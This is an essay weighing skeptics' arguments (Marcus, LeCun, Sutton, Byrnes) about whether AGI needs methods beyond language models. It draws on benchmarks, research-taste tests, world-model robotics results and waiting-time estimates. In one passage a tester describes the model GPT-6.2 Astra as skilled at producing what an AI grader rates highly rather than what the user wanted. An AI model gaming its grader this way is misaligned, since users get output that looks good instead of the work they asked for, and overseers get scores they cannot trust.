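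Marcus (2026) had campaigned for symbolic models of the world for nearly a decade, and in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* he called this "extraordinarily vindicating". He has a point, because many people in the field used to dismiss explicit rules as a relic of the expert systems of the 1980s, and the best systems now depend on them. The proof checker Lean, for example, is entirely symbolic, and without it nobody would trust a 17-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

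But Marcus also thought that somebody would have to build the symbolic part in, because training alone wouldn't produce it. The evidence suggests otherwise. A trained network produced Astra's shorthand, and the programming languages that models use existed long before the models did. The even-numbers failure still occurs when the network works by itself, but a network that can write "output = input" and run it doesn't have to copy the digits by interpolation.

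In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger tested a symbolic program with no neural network. It searches for short rules that reproduce the examples in each puzzle. It solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles at a cost of $0.000035 each, over 5,000 times cheaper than 2025 entries with similar scores. Combined with the neural network that won in 2025, it reached 31.53%, more than either managed alone, which supports joining the two approaches. The much higher scores at the end of 2026 suggest that language models that write their own programs are a better way to join them, though at a far higher price per puzzle.

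The skeptics have largely got the change in methods they asked for. ARC Prize (2025) considers reasoning systems a technology on a par with the invention of language models, which is a bigger change than "scaling up", but it also says that AGI still needs new ideas. The 60% of AAAI's respondents who wanted a system at least half symbolic didn't specify how to measure that share. An agent that reasons with a neural network and checks its work in Lean could be counted as meeting the threshold or falling short of it.

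### Do the new proofs settle it?

Nobody had proved the Riemann hypothesis before November 2026, so no training data contained a proof. If Marcus is claiming that networks can only reproduce what lies between their examples, the AI's proof and the hundreds of other results in mathematics refute it. Even if the AI merely recombined known techniques, as a defender could say, mathematicians do that too, and the limit is a weak one if it still allows AI to solve Millennium Prize problems.

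What the proofs don't establish is that the same ability extends to work that nobody can check so easily. Checking helps enormously. Suppose that one attempt in a thousand at some problem succeeds, and that a company runs 10,000 attempts. The chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 99.995%

The company can use a proof checker to find an attempt that passes. Otherwise, somebody with judgement has to pick out about ten good answers from among 9,990 bad ones. Automatic checking also helps during training, because reinforcement learning needs a score for every attempt. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) gives this as the reason that coding and mathematics have gained most from reinforcement learning.

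However, the models did not find the proofs by brute force alone. No program scored their choices of which lemma to try or which approach to abandon, so they had to develop some ability to recognize promising directions from training that rewarded only the final result. Several experiments have now tested how far that ability carries over to other fields.

### Work that no program can score

*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, November 2026) describes a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. The three computer scientists, who are launching a research organisation on the effects of AI, expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. But when they had leading agents carry out open-ended AI research and write it up, expert reviewers "unambiguously rejected" the agents' papers.

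Other results are similar. METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, Newsroom America reports. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, not even the two that scored highest on its index of benchmarks.

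GPT-6.2 Astra shows the contrast within one model. It was the first to score 100% on ARC-AGI-3, and on the 25 public games it used 64.1% fewer actions than the human baseline. On the day of its release, an early tester, Theo Browne, called it the worst model launch in OpenAI's history, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI翻车！GPT-6.2 Astra被批“史上最差”，内部员工连夜弃用* (2026), though he also praised it as a reviewer that catches problems other models miss. Mowshowitz (2026) found in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that it solves extremely hard problems but has great trouble working out what the user wanted. He thinks it is very good at producing what an AI grader would rate highly, which may not be what the person asked for. These are testers' impressions of one release, but they fit the idea that training has improved the abilities that can be scored.

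The most careful measurement of judgement is a test of research proposals by Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*. They built it as follows:

1. A Claude model wrote proposals for research on AI safety, several for each question.
2. Four experienced researchers scored each question's proposals from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.
3. Baig and colleagues kept only preferences that the researchers held with strong confidence, and only pairs of proposals at least two points apart. That left 92 pairs.
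4. A model sees each pair and has to say which proposal the researchers preferred.

The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers 60% of the time. Baig and colleagues estimate that another researcher would have agreed 77% of the time.

With only 92 pairs, a model guessing at random would usually score between 40% and 60%, and the best of a dozen models guessing independently would typically score about 58%. Fable 5's result is therefore barely distinguishable from luck. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the best models on general tests of AI agents. A model that had acquired the researchers' judgement would almost certainly have done better.

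There are reasons not to make too much of this result. Before discussion, and without the filter for confidence, the researchers agreed only 53% of the time, so people's judgments were also close to chance on most of the original comparisons. A commenter on the forum version of *TASTE* worked out that each person spent about ten minutes on a proposal, while Fable wrote very little before answering and couldn't search the web. Fable did better, at 69%, on pairs of proposals that answered different questions. When both proposals answered the same question, models seem to have given too much weight to how closely each stuck to it.

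The answers counted as right are also opinions, since nobody carried out the proposals to see which worked. *LLMs Don't Have Superhuman Research Taste* instead used the number of citations that papers later received. That measure doesn't rely on a panel, but it favors fashionable work, and the models the paper tested are now old.

Together, these studies are strong evidence of a gap between language models' performance on checkable work and on open-ended work. They don't yet show that the gap is growing, because hardly any studies have measured performance on open-ended work repeatedly.

 

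### What would settle the argument?

Marcus doesn't accept success on ARC-AGI as proof of AGI. He wants to know how robust Astra's symbolic models are outside small games, and he expects "loads of problems" with open-ended tasks in the real world. He has bet Miles Brundage that AI will not complete eight of ten agreed tasks by the end of 2027, and in September 2026 he knew of no AI that had completed any of them. If he loses, it would be hard for him to maintain that language models with tools are missing something essential.

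Chollet's foundation judges how close AI is to AGI by the remaining gap between people and AI in learning new skills. By that measure, AGI arrives when nobody can devise a task that people learn easily and AI doesn't. Faisal reports that the foundation plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require genuinely new ideas. These tasks may not measure that gap, because most skilled professionals seldom have a genuinely new idea at work. If ordinary people can't pass the new test either, an AI's failure won't show that it falls short of AGI.

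Kapoor and colleagues have the clearest test, because they plan to repeat their research experiment regularly with better models. If expert reviewers start accepting the agents' papers, language models are getting better at handling what is new.

People who expect AGI soon should accept that the same kind of evidence could prove them wrong. The AI Futures Project expects AI that can replace the best human researchers to arrive in 2027, and such a system would need excellent judgement about which research is worth doing. If reviewers are still rejecting the agents' papers at the end of 2027, and the newest models still do no better than chance on a larger version of the TASTE test, that forecast will have failed, however high the scores in mathematics and programming are.

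## Must AGI learn from the physical world and from experience?

Yann LeCun and Richard Sutton, both winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, doubt that symbols written by people, such as those in puzzles, proofs and research proposals, are enough for an AI to reach general intelligence. LeCun thinks AI has to learn how the physical world works, mostly by watching it. Sutton thinks it has to keep learning from the results of its own actions.

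Both arguments are about real weaknesses, which are clearest in robots and driverless cars. But they are arguments for changing deep learning, not for building a new kind of computer. AGI that only has to do office work may not need physical experience, though it probably needs some way to learn on the job.

### LeCun's case against text

LeCun developed the convolutional neural network, a design for recognising images, in the late 1980s. He later spent 12 years as chief AI scientist at Meta (Dina, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, 2026). He left to start AMI Labs, which has raised $1.03 billion to build an alternative to language models (Tech Times, *Yann LeCun World Models Bet*, 2026). In September 2026 he told a conference of computer-vision researchers to stop working on LLMs.

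In that talk, transcribed in Leiphone's *Yann LeCun 万字演讲*, he accepted that AI can write code, do mathematics and pass the bar exam. But a ten-year-old can clear a table and load a dishwasher the first time they are asked, and nobody can build a robot that does the same. He has called language systems "completely helpless when it comes to the physical world", according to Fortune (2026).

His explanation is that babies learn physics by watching. Dawid and LeCun (2023), in *Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models*, note that between their second and sixth months babies grasp that hidden objects still exist and that solid things don't pass through each other. They grasp gravity and inertia at around ten months. A language model learns only from what people have written, which seldom includes the things every toddler knows.

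LeCun supports this with a sum. The public text on the Internet comes to about 30 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words), which would take one person about 400,000 years to read. He compares it with what a child has seen by the age of four, using the figure for waking hours in Sina's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026):

text: 30 trillion tokens × 3 bytes ≈ 10¹⁴ bytes

sight: 2 million nerve fibres × 1 byte a second × 16,000 hours ≈ 10¹⁴ bytes

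LeCun's arithmetic is right, but it doesn't support his conclusion that training on text alone can never produce human-level AI. Most of what the eye sends to the brain repeats what it sent a moment earlier, so the number of raw bytes is a poor measure of how much there is to learn. Children born blind get none of this data and still grow up intelligent.

LeCun's own research also shows that the quantity of data isn't the main obstacle. For *V-JEPA 2*, a project he worked on at Meta, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) trained a model on more than a million hours of video. That is over 60 times as long as a four-year-old has been awake, yet a robot using the model picked up a box in only a quarter of its attempts.

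Some knowledge, such as how a cup starts to slip from a hand, may hardly appear in text. This is a better argument than the one about bytes. But it is a reason to add other kinds of data, and developers of leading models already train them on images as well as text.

### Do errors compound?

LeCun's other argument concerns how a language model writes. It produces one token at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next. In talks from 2023 onwards, he supposed that every token has some chance *e* of taking the answer off course for good:

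chance that *n* tokens are all correct = (1 − *e*)ⁿ

If *e* is 0.001, the chance is 90% after 100 tokens, 37% after 1,000 and about 0.005% after 10,000. LeCun concluded that fixing this would require a major redesign.

The formula assumes that errors are independent and permanent, and they are neither. A few decisions carry most of the risk of error, and many tokens, such as the second half of a long word, carry almost none. There are also many good ways to continue a sentence. Writing more can even improve accuracy, as when a model works through a problem before answering.

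The assumption that errors are permanent matters more. Suppose a model goes off course with a chance of 0.001 at each step, but once off course has a chance *r* of 0.01 at each step of noticing and getting back. In the long run,

share of steps on course = *r* ÷ (*r* + *e*) = 0.01 ÷ 0.011 ≈ 91%

That share stays at 91% however long the answer is. A system that had to write the 17 million lines of the Riemann proof without correcting anything would need an error rate of about one in 25 million lines to have a 50% chance of success. With a proof checker to identify its mistakes, it can succeed with a far higher error rate.

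Even without any correction, the formula sets no fixed limit on length. The chance of success falls to 50% at a length of about 0.69 ÷ *e*, so halving the error rate doubles that length. METR's time horizons rose from about one hour to 27 hours in twenty months, which shows that developers have cut the error rate, improved correction or done both, without the redesign LeCun called for.

Part of LeCun's argument still holds. The chance of recovering from a mistake is high when a program flags it. When nothing does, the chance may be close to zero, and errors would then build up much as LeCun described. His formula therefore gives people who expect AGI soon a reason to worry about long projects with no clear feedback.

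### Predicting less than everything

LeCun's alternative, the joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), is a way to build a world model, an internal model that lets a system predict what will happen next and what its actions would cause.

A language model can give a probability to every possible next token because the list is finite. Nobody can list every possible next frame of a video. If a camera pans across a room, the present frame contains no information about who is standing just outside it. A network forced to predict every pixel tends to average the possibilities, which gives a blur. JEPA avoids the problem by predicting a summary of the scene. Assran and colleagues trained theirs as follows:

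1. One network, the encoder, turns each patch of video into a list of numbers, called a representation.
2. A program hides parts of the video. A second network, the predictor, has to predict the representations of the hidden parts from the visible ones.
3. Training adjusts both networks to make the predictions more accurate. Nobody can predict the exact position of every blade of grass, so the encoder gains by leaving it out and keeping things like the path of a moving ball.
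4. The researchers then fix the encoder's weights and train a new predictor on 62 hours of robot recordings. Given the current representation and a movement of the arm, it predicts the next representation.

At the third step, the model could make perfect predictions without learning anything if the encoder gave every video the same representation. Assran and colleagues prevent this by taking the target representations from a slowly changing copy of the encoder. *LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) instead adds a penalty that keeps the representations spread out. Its model has only 15 million weights and trains on one graphics processor in a few hours.

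To use the world model, someone gives the robot a picture of the result they want. The planner then looks for the actions with the lowest cost:

cost = distance between the predicted representation after the actions and the representation of the goal picture

It tries 800 random candidates, keeps the best, draws new candidates close to those, and repeats this ten times. The robot carries out the first action, looks at the new scene and plans again. LeCun (2023) describes reasoning and planning in general as "energy minimization", where the energy is a cost like this one.

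The method needs no reward and no demonstration of the task. It also chose an action in 16 seconds, while a system that planned by generating video took four minutes. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), a survey of world models, puts the speed advantage at about 15 times, which if anything understates it. The video system tested only 80 candidates in each round, about a tenth as many as JEPA, so JEPA was about 150 times as fast per candidate.

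LeCun's full design, as Dawid and LeCun describe it, is a stack of JEPAs. The lower levels predict the next moments in detail, and the higher levels predict further ahead in less detail. A system could then plan a journey without planning every footstep. The robot experiments so far use only one level.

### What world models have shown so far

The largest test of the idea came in October 2026, when Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues at Meta trained predictors with up to 8 billion weights on recordings from 12 kinds of robot (*RoboJEPA*). The table compares the largest predictor with the 2025 model and with π0.5, a robot-control model that takes written instructions.

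| Model | Instructions | Grasp | Lift | Pick and place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2 (2025) | Goal pictures, including two intermediate ones for pick and place | 65% (cup), 25% (box) | – | 80% (cup), 65% (box) |
| RoboJEPA (2026) | One picture of the final result | 67% | 50% | 27% |
| π0.5 | Text | 5% | 0% | 53% |

RoboJEPA had to work out the intermediate stages itself, so the two JEPA rows don't show a decline. Zholus and colleagues also warn against comparing it directly with π0.5, which was trained and instructed differently. They suspect π0.5 failed at lifting because its training data rarely contained the word "lift". But π0.5, which takes written instructions, did twice as well on the hardest task, so LeCun's approach has no clear lead in the field where it should be strongest.

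Errors also compound in world models. To look several steps ahead, a JEPA feeds its predictions back in as input, as a language model does. Assran and colleagues list the resulting accumulation of errors among its limitations. Zholus and colleagues reduced the problem by training the model on ten steps of its own predictions instead of two. Reinforcement learning similarly trains language models on text they generated.

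Encouragingly, RoboJEPA improved predictably with more training compute. In simulation, it learned to move the arm with about 10²⁰ operations, to get around an obstacle with 10²¹ to 10²², and to push an object towards a target with about 10²². The largest model used just under 10²³ operations, fewer than GPT-3 took in 2020, so world models may simply be at an earlier stage than language models. But the curve fitted to its results suggests that the 8-billion-weight model was already close to the best possible with the data and training method used.

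AMI Labs has published even less to judge it by. It lists industrial control, robotics and healthcare among its intended uses but reports no results. In September 2026 its head of world models said the company was in a "research and building phase", according to ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026), a summary of a TechCrunch article.

Other companies are pursuing world models of the kind LeCun rejects. World Labs' *Atlas* (2026) generates images, video and 3D scenes, and the company expects it to keep improving with more compute. If that approach works, LeCun could still be right that AI needs to learn from the physical world, but wrong about the method.

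### Sutton's argument from experience

Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, raises an objection that would apply even to a model trained on every video ever made. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said that a language model learns to predict what a person would say, not what will happen. An animal pursuing a goal acts, compares the result with what it expected, and learns from the difference. A user may tell a language model that it was wrong, but its weights stay as they were when training ended.

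LeCun agrees about the problem. In *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*, Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026) write that AI models learn "essentially nothing" once deployed. When the world changes, engineers have to collect new data and rebuild the model, so the engineers do the learning. Adding more data beforehand can't solve this, because real life always produces cases that nobody recorded.

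The two men disagree about the remedy. Sutton puts trial and error at the center. Dawid and LeCun compare learning to a cake in which prediction is the cake and reinforcement learning only the cherry on top, because a reward supplies a few bits of information and a video supplies millions. Dupoux and colleagues have proposed, but not yet built, a system with one component that learns by observation, another that learns by action, and a third that decides when to use each. A toddler with a new toy switches between the two kinds of learning, sometimes banging the toy about and sometimes watching another child.

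In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), Sutton and David Silver of Google DeepMind also argue that a system that imitates people can't get far beyond what people already know. They contrast imitation with AlphaProof, a mathematics program that began with about 100,000 human proofs and then generated 100 million more by trial and error, using a proof checker.

That example also supports the other side, because it shows that experience need not be physical and that deep learning can already use it. The models behind the mathematical results of 2026 had also trained by reinforcement learning, so they had not learned only by imitation. OpenAI's agents settled a famous question about the equations of fluid flow without any physical experience of fluids.

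### Can a model with fixed weights keep learning?

A language model can learn a lot without changing its weights, because anything in its context (the text it can process at one time) affects what it does next. An agent can also keep notes and read them later, which is how the contest entry for ARC-AGI-3 learned the rules of unfamiliar games.

This works best for facts and rules that fit in a few lines. An agent that can hold a million tokens, and reads and writes 50 a second, would fill its context in under six hours and then have to summarise or discard material. Good notes can preserve a client's preferences from one month to the next. It is less clear that they can preserve a skill, such as a negotiator's sense of when to stop pushing, which people get from practice and often can't put into words.

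The second reply is that developers retrain their models. If a company records what went wrong in this month's work and uses it in the next round of reinforcement learning, the model learns from experience, with a delay. Every copy of the model then has the lesson, an advantage human employees lack. But the company has to know which attempts failed, and a lesson that matters only to one small customer may never enter the training data.

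Researchers have also begun to let models change their weights while working. Ying Wang, LeCun and two colleagues at New York University built *AdaJEPA* (2026), a world model that adapts while it plans. Each action supplies a training example, because the robot can compare what happened with what it predicted. NYU CDS's *The CDS Monthly Research Feature* (2026) gives the example of an object that turns out to be lighter than expected.

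In *JEPA-TTT*, Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026) tested continued learning for longer. They made eight different changes to how a trained world model's environment behaved. After 500 attempts, the model that kept learning had 83% less prediction error on average than the frozen one, and its planning performance was 153% better.

Such training is known to risk erasing what a network learned earlier. Zhang and colleagues keep past observations in a growing store and draw training examples from it at random. This is manageable for a few control tasks, but would be much harder for a language model that thousands of companies use for different work. The developer would also have to find a way to test a model that changed every day. Even so, these results count against the claim that neural networks cannot learn continually, and all of them use ordinary deep learning on ordinary computers.

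### What Waymo's cars show

Driving tests both arguments because it is physical, full of rare events and already a business. LeCun often points out that a 17-year-old learns to drive in about 20 hours, while companies with recordings of billions of hours of driving still can't build a car that can drive itself everywhere and in all conditions. He says the cars that come closest rely on a great deal of engineering, including explicit world models that people designed.

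Waymo's cars give more than half a million rides a week. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, a November 2026 article in Fortune, reports that the company analysed more than 270 million driverless miles and found 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had. An American who drives 13,500 miles a year would need 20,000 years to drive 270 million miles.

On 11 November, California nevertheless barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, after several drove into a stretch closed for construction and one tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo says nobody was hurt. It then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year.

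Almost any new driver would know not to overtake a police car that is blocking the road. LeCun and Sutton would predict this failure in a system that can only handle situations it has met in training. The cars also didn't learn from their mistake, which fits Sutton's complaint. Waymo took them off the freeway so that its engineers could learn from it.

LeCun is right that these cars don't learn as people do, but they still do most of the job better than people. The injury figures come from Waymo's own analysis and cover only the places where Waymo chooses to operate, but those limits are unlikely to account for a difference of 82%. A machine that learns far less efficiently than a teenager can still be much safer than the average driver, because it never gets tired or looks at a phone.

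### Does office work need any of this?

LeCun dislikes the term AGI because he thinks human intelligence is itself highly specialised. He would judge a system by how quickly it learns new tasks and how wide a range it can learn, which is close to Chollet's view. By that standard, AI is far behind humans. It is also far from meeting any definition that includes physical work, such as the definition of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) in AI Impacts' surveys, because robots that succeed about half the time at picking up and placing an object are not close to replacing plumbers.

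LEAP's definition excludes physical tasks, but some office jobs require knowing how physical objects behave. A mechanical engineer has to predict that a bracket will bend, and an insurance assessor has to judge from photographs whether a dent came from the accident described. These jobs count towards LEAP's test, but much of the necessary knowledge is in textbooks, pictures and simulation software. The AI can also fail a tenth of the tasks in each job and still pass. Physical experience would probably help, but there is little evidence that it is essential.

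Sutton's objection is harder to avoid. LEAP compares the AI with a professional at the 90th percentile, who has usually had years to learn the habits of an employer, its clients and its software. METR's tasks don't measure the effect of that experience, because the people it times are also new to the work. A highly capable AI that keeps only written notes from one week to the next may do most jobs well, but it would struggle in those where the best tenth outperform the rest because of what they have learned on the job.

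A company could test this by giving one agent the same job for six months without retraining it, and comparing its progress with that of a person who started the same day. If the agent improved as much from its notes as the person did from experience, fixed weights would not be a serious obstacle to AGI in office work.

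## If a new method is needed, how long would it delay AGI?

LeCun, Sutton and Marcus all think that AGI needs something today's language models lack. If they are right, AGI is not necessarily far off. The delay depends on how large the missing advance is, how long researchers take to find it and how much work remains afterwards. A change within deep learning might take anything from a few years to several decades, while a new kind of machine would probably take much longer.

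### A rule for waiting times

Scott Alexander estimated the wait in *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, published in Astral Codex Ten in May 2026. He used Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something will probably last about as long again as it already has, and applied it to the gap between two breakthroughs.

One way to derive the rule is to assume that the present is a random moment in that gap. If *a* years have passed since the last breakthrough:

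1. The share of the gap that has already passed is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%.
2. The wait will exceed *t* years only if that share is less than *a* ÷ (*a* + *t*).
3. The chance of this is also *a* ÷ (*a* + *t*), because every share is equally likely.

The chance of waiting longer than *t* is one half when *t* equals *a*, so the median wait is as long as the time already passed. There is a 25% chance that the breakthrough comes within a third of that time.

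The transformer was nine years old when Alexander wrote, so the rule gives a median wait of nine years for another advance of that size, and a 25% chance of one within three. He dates modern deep learning to 2010, so for an advance of that size the median wait is 16 years, with a 25% chance of one within about five. He argues that someone who thinks AGI needs another advance of either size should therefore see a 25% chance of that advance within three to five years. Many people expect language models alone to reach AGI in about the same time.

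The rule also gives a 25% chance of waiting more than 27 years for an advance comparable to the transformer, or more than 48 years for one comparable to deep learning. This makes the rule a good argument that AGI could come soon even if it needs a new method, but a much weaker argument that it will come soon.

### Which breakthrough starts the clock?

The length of the delay depends heavily on which past advance the missing one is assumed to resemble. The table shows the rule applied to the digital computer and to every landmark on Alexander's list except the chatbots of 2022. Alexander dates the first neural networks only to the 1950s, so the table uses 1956.

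| The next advance must be as big as | Years since | 25% chance by | 50% chance by | Chance within ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning at length before answering (2024) | 2 | 2027 | 2028 | 83% |
| The transformer (2017) | 9 | 2029 | 2035 | 53% |
| Modern deep learning (2010) | 16 | 2031 | 2042 | 38% |
| Networks with several layers (1967) | 59 | 2046 | 2085 | 14% |
| The first neural networks (1950s) | 70 | 2049 | 2096 | 13% |
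| The digital computer (1945) | 81 | 2053 | 2107 | 11% |

LeCun and Sutton want changes within deep learning, so the transformer is a reasonable comparison for what they propose. Marcus wants to combine deep learning with something else, which may be a bigger step. Anyone who thinks AGI requires abandoning neural networks altogether has to go back to the 1950s for a comparison. Even then, the rule gives a 25% chance of the breakthrough by 2049, a year before the LEAP panel's median date for AGI.

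People can also disagree about when the last big advance happened. ARC Prize considers reasoning systems as important as the invention of language models. If so, the wait for another advance of that size began in 2024, and the median wait is two years instead of nine.

After finding a new method, developers would still have to make it work at full scale. ChatGPT came five years after the transformer. Alexander replies that companies spent most of that time scaling up, and that a new method could use the computing power they now have. But his own list of landmarks also includes training chatbots on human feedback, in 2022, so ChatGPT needed another new idea as well as more computing power. His reply also fails if AGI needs a new kind of machine, because companies would have to develop and manufacture the hardware, and their existing data centers might be of little use. In that case, 2107 is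 probably too early.

### Correcting the rule

Lindy's law depends only on the time since the last breakthrough, so it gives strange results just after one. In 2018, a year after the transformer, it would have implied a 50% chance of another advance of that size by 2019.

*Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021) had already dealt with a similar problem. It imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began as a field, and has since heard only how much effort has gone into AI and that nobody has built AGI. Under Laplace's rule of succession, this person would put the chance of AGI by 2036 at 20%. But the same rule would have put the chance at 50% in the first year of research and 91% in the first ten, which is absurd for such an ambitious project.

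Davidson's solution was to include an initial guess at the difficulty. In the simplest version of his model, if *m* is the median number of years that people should have expected the work to take when it began, then

chance of waiting more than *t* years = (*a* + *m*) ÷ (*a* + *m* + *t*)

Alexander's rule is the same formula with *m* set to zero, as if researchers should have expected the next breakthrough immediately. His list suggests setting *m* to 11 years instead, the median of the gaps between advances at least as big as the transformer (about 11, 43 and 7 years). Adding 11 to the nine years since the transformer gives a median wait of 20 years, until 2046, and a 25% chance of a breakthrough by about 2033.

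Three gaps are very little data, and Alexander would consider 20 years too long. He expects breakthroughs to come faster than Lindy's law implies because AI has far more researchers than it used to and AI itself will soon contribute. The gaps on his full list have shrunk to seven, five and two years since 2010, but this may reflect the same bias towards recent events as Kurzweil's chart of milestones.

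A more serious problem is that the next big advance may not be the one AGI needs. If only a third of such advances would supply the missing ability, the 25% chance by 2033 falls to about 8%. AGI could also need two separate advances. If researchers look for both at once and success in one doesn't affect the other, the chance of having both by any given date is the square of the chance of having one. The median wait then rises from 20 years to 48, and the chance of having both reaches 25% only in 2046. Skeptics therefore have a stronger case for a late date if they argue that AGI needs several advances rather than one.

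### How long did other research goals take?

Davidson applied his model to AGI as a whole, which he defined as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more money. To choose the initial guess, he looked at how long other difficult goals had taken. Scientists and engineers took a median of 75 years to reach the 11 ambitious goals he listed, which would put AGI in 2031, counting from 1956. But the list leaves out goals that nobody reached, so 75 years is too optimistic. He also used data on notable mathematical conjectures, which had about a 1 in 170 chance of being settled in any given year.

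Davidson put the chance of achieving AGI in the first year of AI research at 1 in 300, with a plausible range from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. Counting each year as one attempt gives AGI a 4% chance by 2036. But the number of researchers and the amount of computing power were both growing quickly, so a recent year should count as more attempts than a year in the 1960s. Counting attempts by researchers' time raised the figure to 8%, and by computing power to 15%. His overall estimate was 8% by 2036, with a plausible range of 1–18%, and 20% by 2100.

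Davidson deliberately left out of the model how close AI seems to be to AGI, and he lists this among its weaknesses. The model is therefore a poor forecast for anyone who thinks recent progress is relevant. It is more useful for someone who thinks language models are no evidence of when AGI will come, because that person has roughly the same evidence as the isolated person the model imagines. Even a skeptic this thorough should give AGI a chance of several percent by 2036. Most skeptics should give it a higher chance, since LeCun and Marcus both expect AGI to keep parts of deep learning.

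### A long search, then a short finish

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher at the Astera Institute, thinks language models will never become AGI, but that AGI could follow very quickly once somebody finds the right method. *Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025) argues that researchers have yet to discover a "simple(ish) core of intelligence", and cites the human brain as evidence. The brain's cortex consists of about 100 million similar units, and the instructions for building it fit in a small genome. Yet it enabled people to invent farming, science and computers, none of which our ancestors needed on the savannah.

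Byrnes expects most of the work to come before a brain-like method looks useful. He guesses that once the method is clearly relevant to AGI, reaching superintelligence would take at most 30 person-years of research and two calendar years. He estimates that the same progress takes millions of person-years in the "AI 2027" scenario. He also thinks one gaming graphics card could be enough to train such a system.

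He expects the last stage to be so short because the two kinds of system learn differently. Language models get most of their ability from imitating people. Imitation makes them useful early but helps less as they approach the limits of human knowledge. A brain-like system would have to work things out for itself, as AlphaZero did when it learned board games by playing against itself. Getting AlphaZero to the level of a skilled human was hard, but making it far better than any human took little extra work.

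The brain shows that some physical system can learn this way, but it doesn't show that engineers can find the method soon or that the last stage will be short. AlphaZero is also a favorable example, because board games have exact rules and a clear winner, which most work lacks. Byrnes concedes that sudden, highly profitable breakthroughs that people could have made years earlier are rare, though he names a few, such as wheels on suitcases.

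He also cited the Riemann hypothesis as a problem that might have an elegant solution nobody had found. The AI-assisted proof of November 2026 is extremely long. A shorter one may exist, but the example suggests that some hard problems have complicated answers and that language models can help find them.

Byrnes guesses that AGI is "probably 5–25 years" away, which from 2025 means 2030 to 2050. The LEAP panel's median is at the late end of that range, so Byrnes, one of the firmest critics of language models, doesn't expect AGI especially late.

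Thane Ruthenis's *A Bear Case* (2025) gives similar dates but a different picture of the years in between. He expected language models to keep improving, but in ways that had less and less to do with general intelligence, until someone found a different approach at some unknown point, probably in the 2030s. His date was a rough guess based on how many new ideas seemed to be missing, and he wrote that he wasn't fully committed to the prediction. AI's mathematical results in 2026 are hard to reconcile with a slowdown, but its poor results on open-ended research are close to what he expected.

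### Would anyone notice that a method was missing?

Alexander has a second argument for a short delay. He thinks companies won't risk switching to a new method while language models still improve with scale. If that improvement stops, he expects a few months of confusion while companies try alternatives researchers have already proposed. Progress would then resume at the old rate, so existing trends would still give roughly the right date for AGI even if language models never reached it.

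This assumes that companies will notice when language models stop getting closer to AGI. Byrnes gave a reason to doubt it in an early 2026 interview with Liron, the host of the podcast *Doom Debates*. He used to say that language models would plateau, but he withdrew the word because chess engines haven't plateaued either. They keep getting better at chess without getting closer to general intelligence. Language models could similarly keep improving at mathematics and programming, and earning more money, without gaining the missing ability. Companies would then have little reason to look for another method, and the wait could be much longer than a few months.

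In the same interview, Byrnes admitted that he would probably have underestimated what language models can now do if he had been forced to guess in advance. He still expects them to struggle with work that is unlike anything in their training data.

### Could AI find the missing method itself?

If AI doubled the speed of the search for a new method, a median wait of 20 years would become ten. METR's estimate that Anthropic is progressing twice as fast doesn't establish such a speedup, because it measures improvement on well-specified tasks, not the discovery of new methods. Byrnes expects language models to help with the search only in the way earlier research tools have, such as Google and programming libraries.

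The best evidence on this question comes from *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), which tests how well models choose experiments in AI research. The model describes an experiment in words, and a separate AI system, the same one in every run, writes the code, runs it and reports the result. The model then uses that result to choose its next experiment, and can use up to 40 hours of computing on a single chip. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts to work on eight tasks under the same conditions, with at least two experts on each, and compared the models with the best human attempt at each task.

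Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as those best attempts (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), meaning it reached a comparable score with less than half the computing. This efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, while the quality of the final results has doubled only every 14.6 months, with no clear acceleration. AI's efficiency at reaching good results is therefore improving much faster than its ability to produce new ones.

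Jaffe and Sherburn also used a model to check how original the work was. Among 540 final submissions from AI systems, it found many that combined or modified known techniques, but none with a major component new to the literature. It also found none in about 1,600 other experiments from the most efficient runs. The human experts' submissions had none either, so the tasks may have given nobody much reason to invent anything.

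Looking for a new method is harder than these tasks in other ways. Researchers have to decide which problem to work on, a choice TasteVal doesn't test, and they often have no reliable score for measuring their progress. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, Claude Opus 5.0's efficiency fell by about half, though with so few tasks the drop could be due to chance. Models also did little better than chance when Baig and colleagues had them judge research proposals.

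Jaffe and Sherburn calculated from their result that the median date for superintelligence in the AI Futures Project's model would move from mid-2030 to late 2028 if the trend continued and AI got better at choosing problems as fast as it gets better at choosing experiments. They call this a naive extrapolation. Someone who thinks AGI needs a new method has no reason to accept it, because choosing the right problem may be what AI can't yet do.

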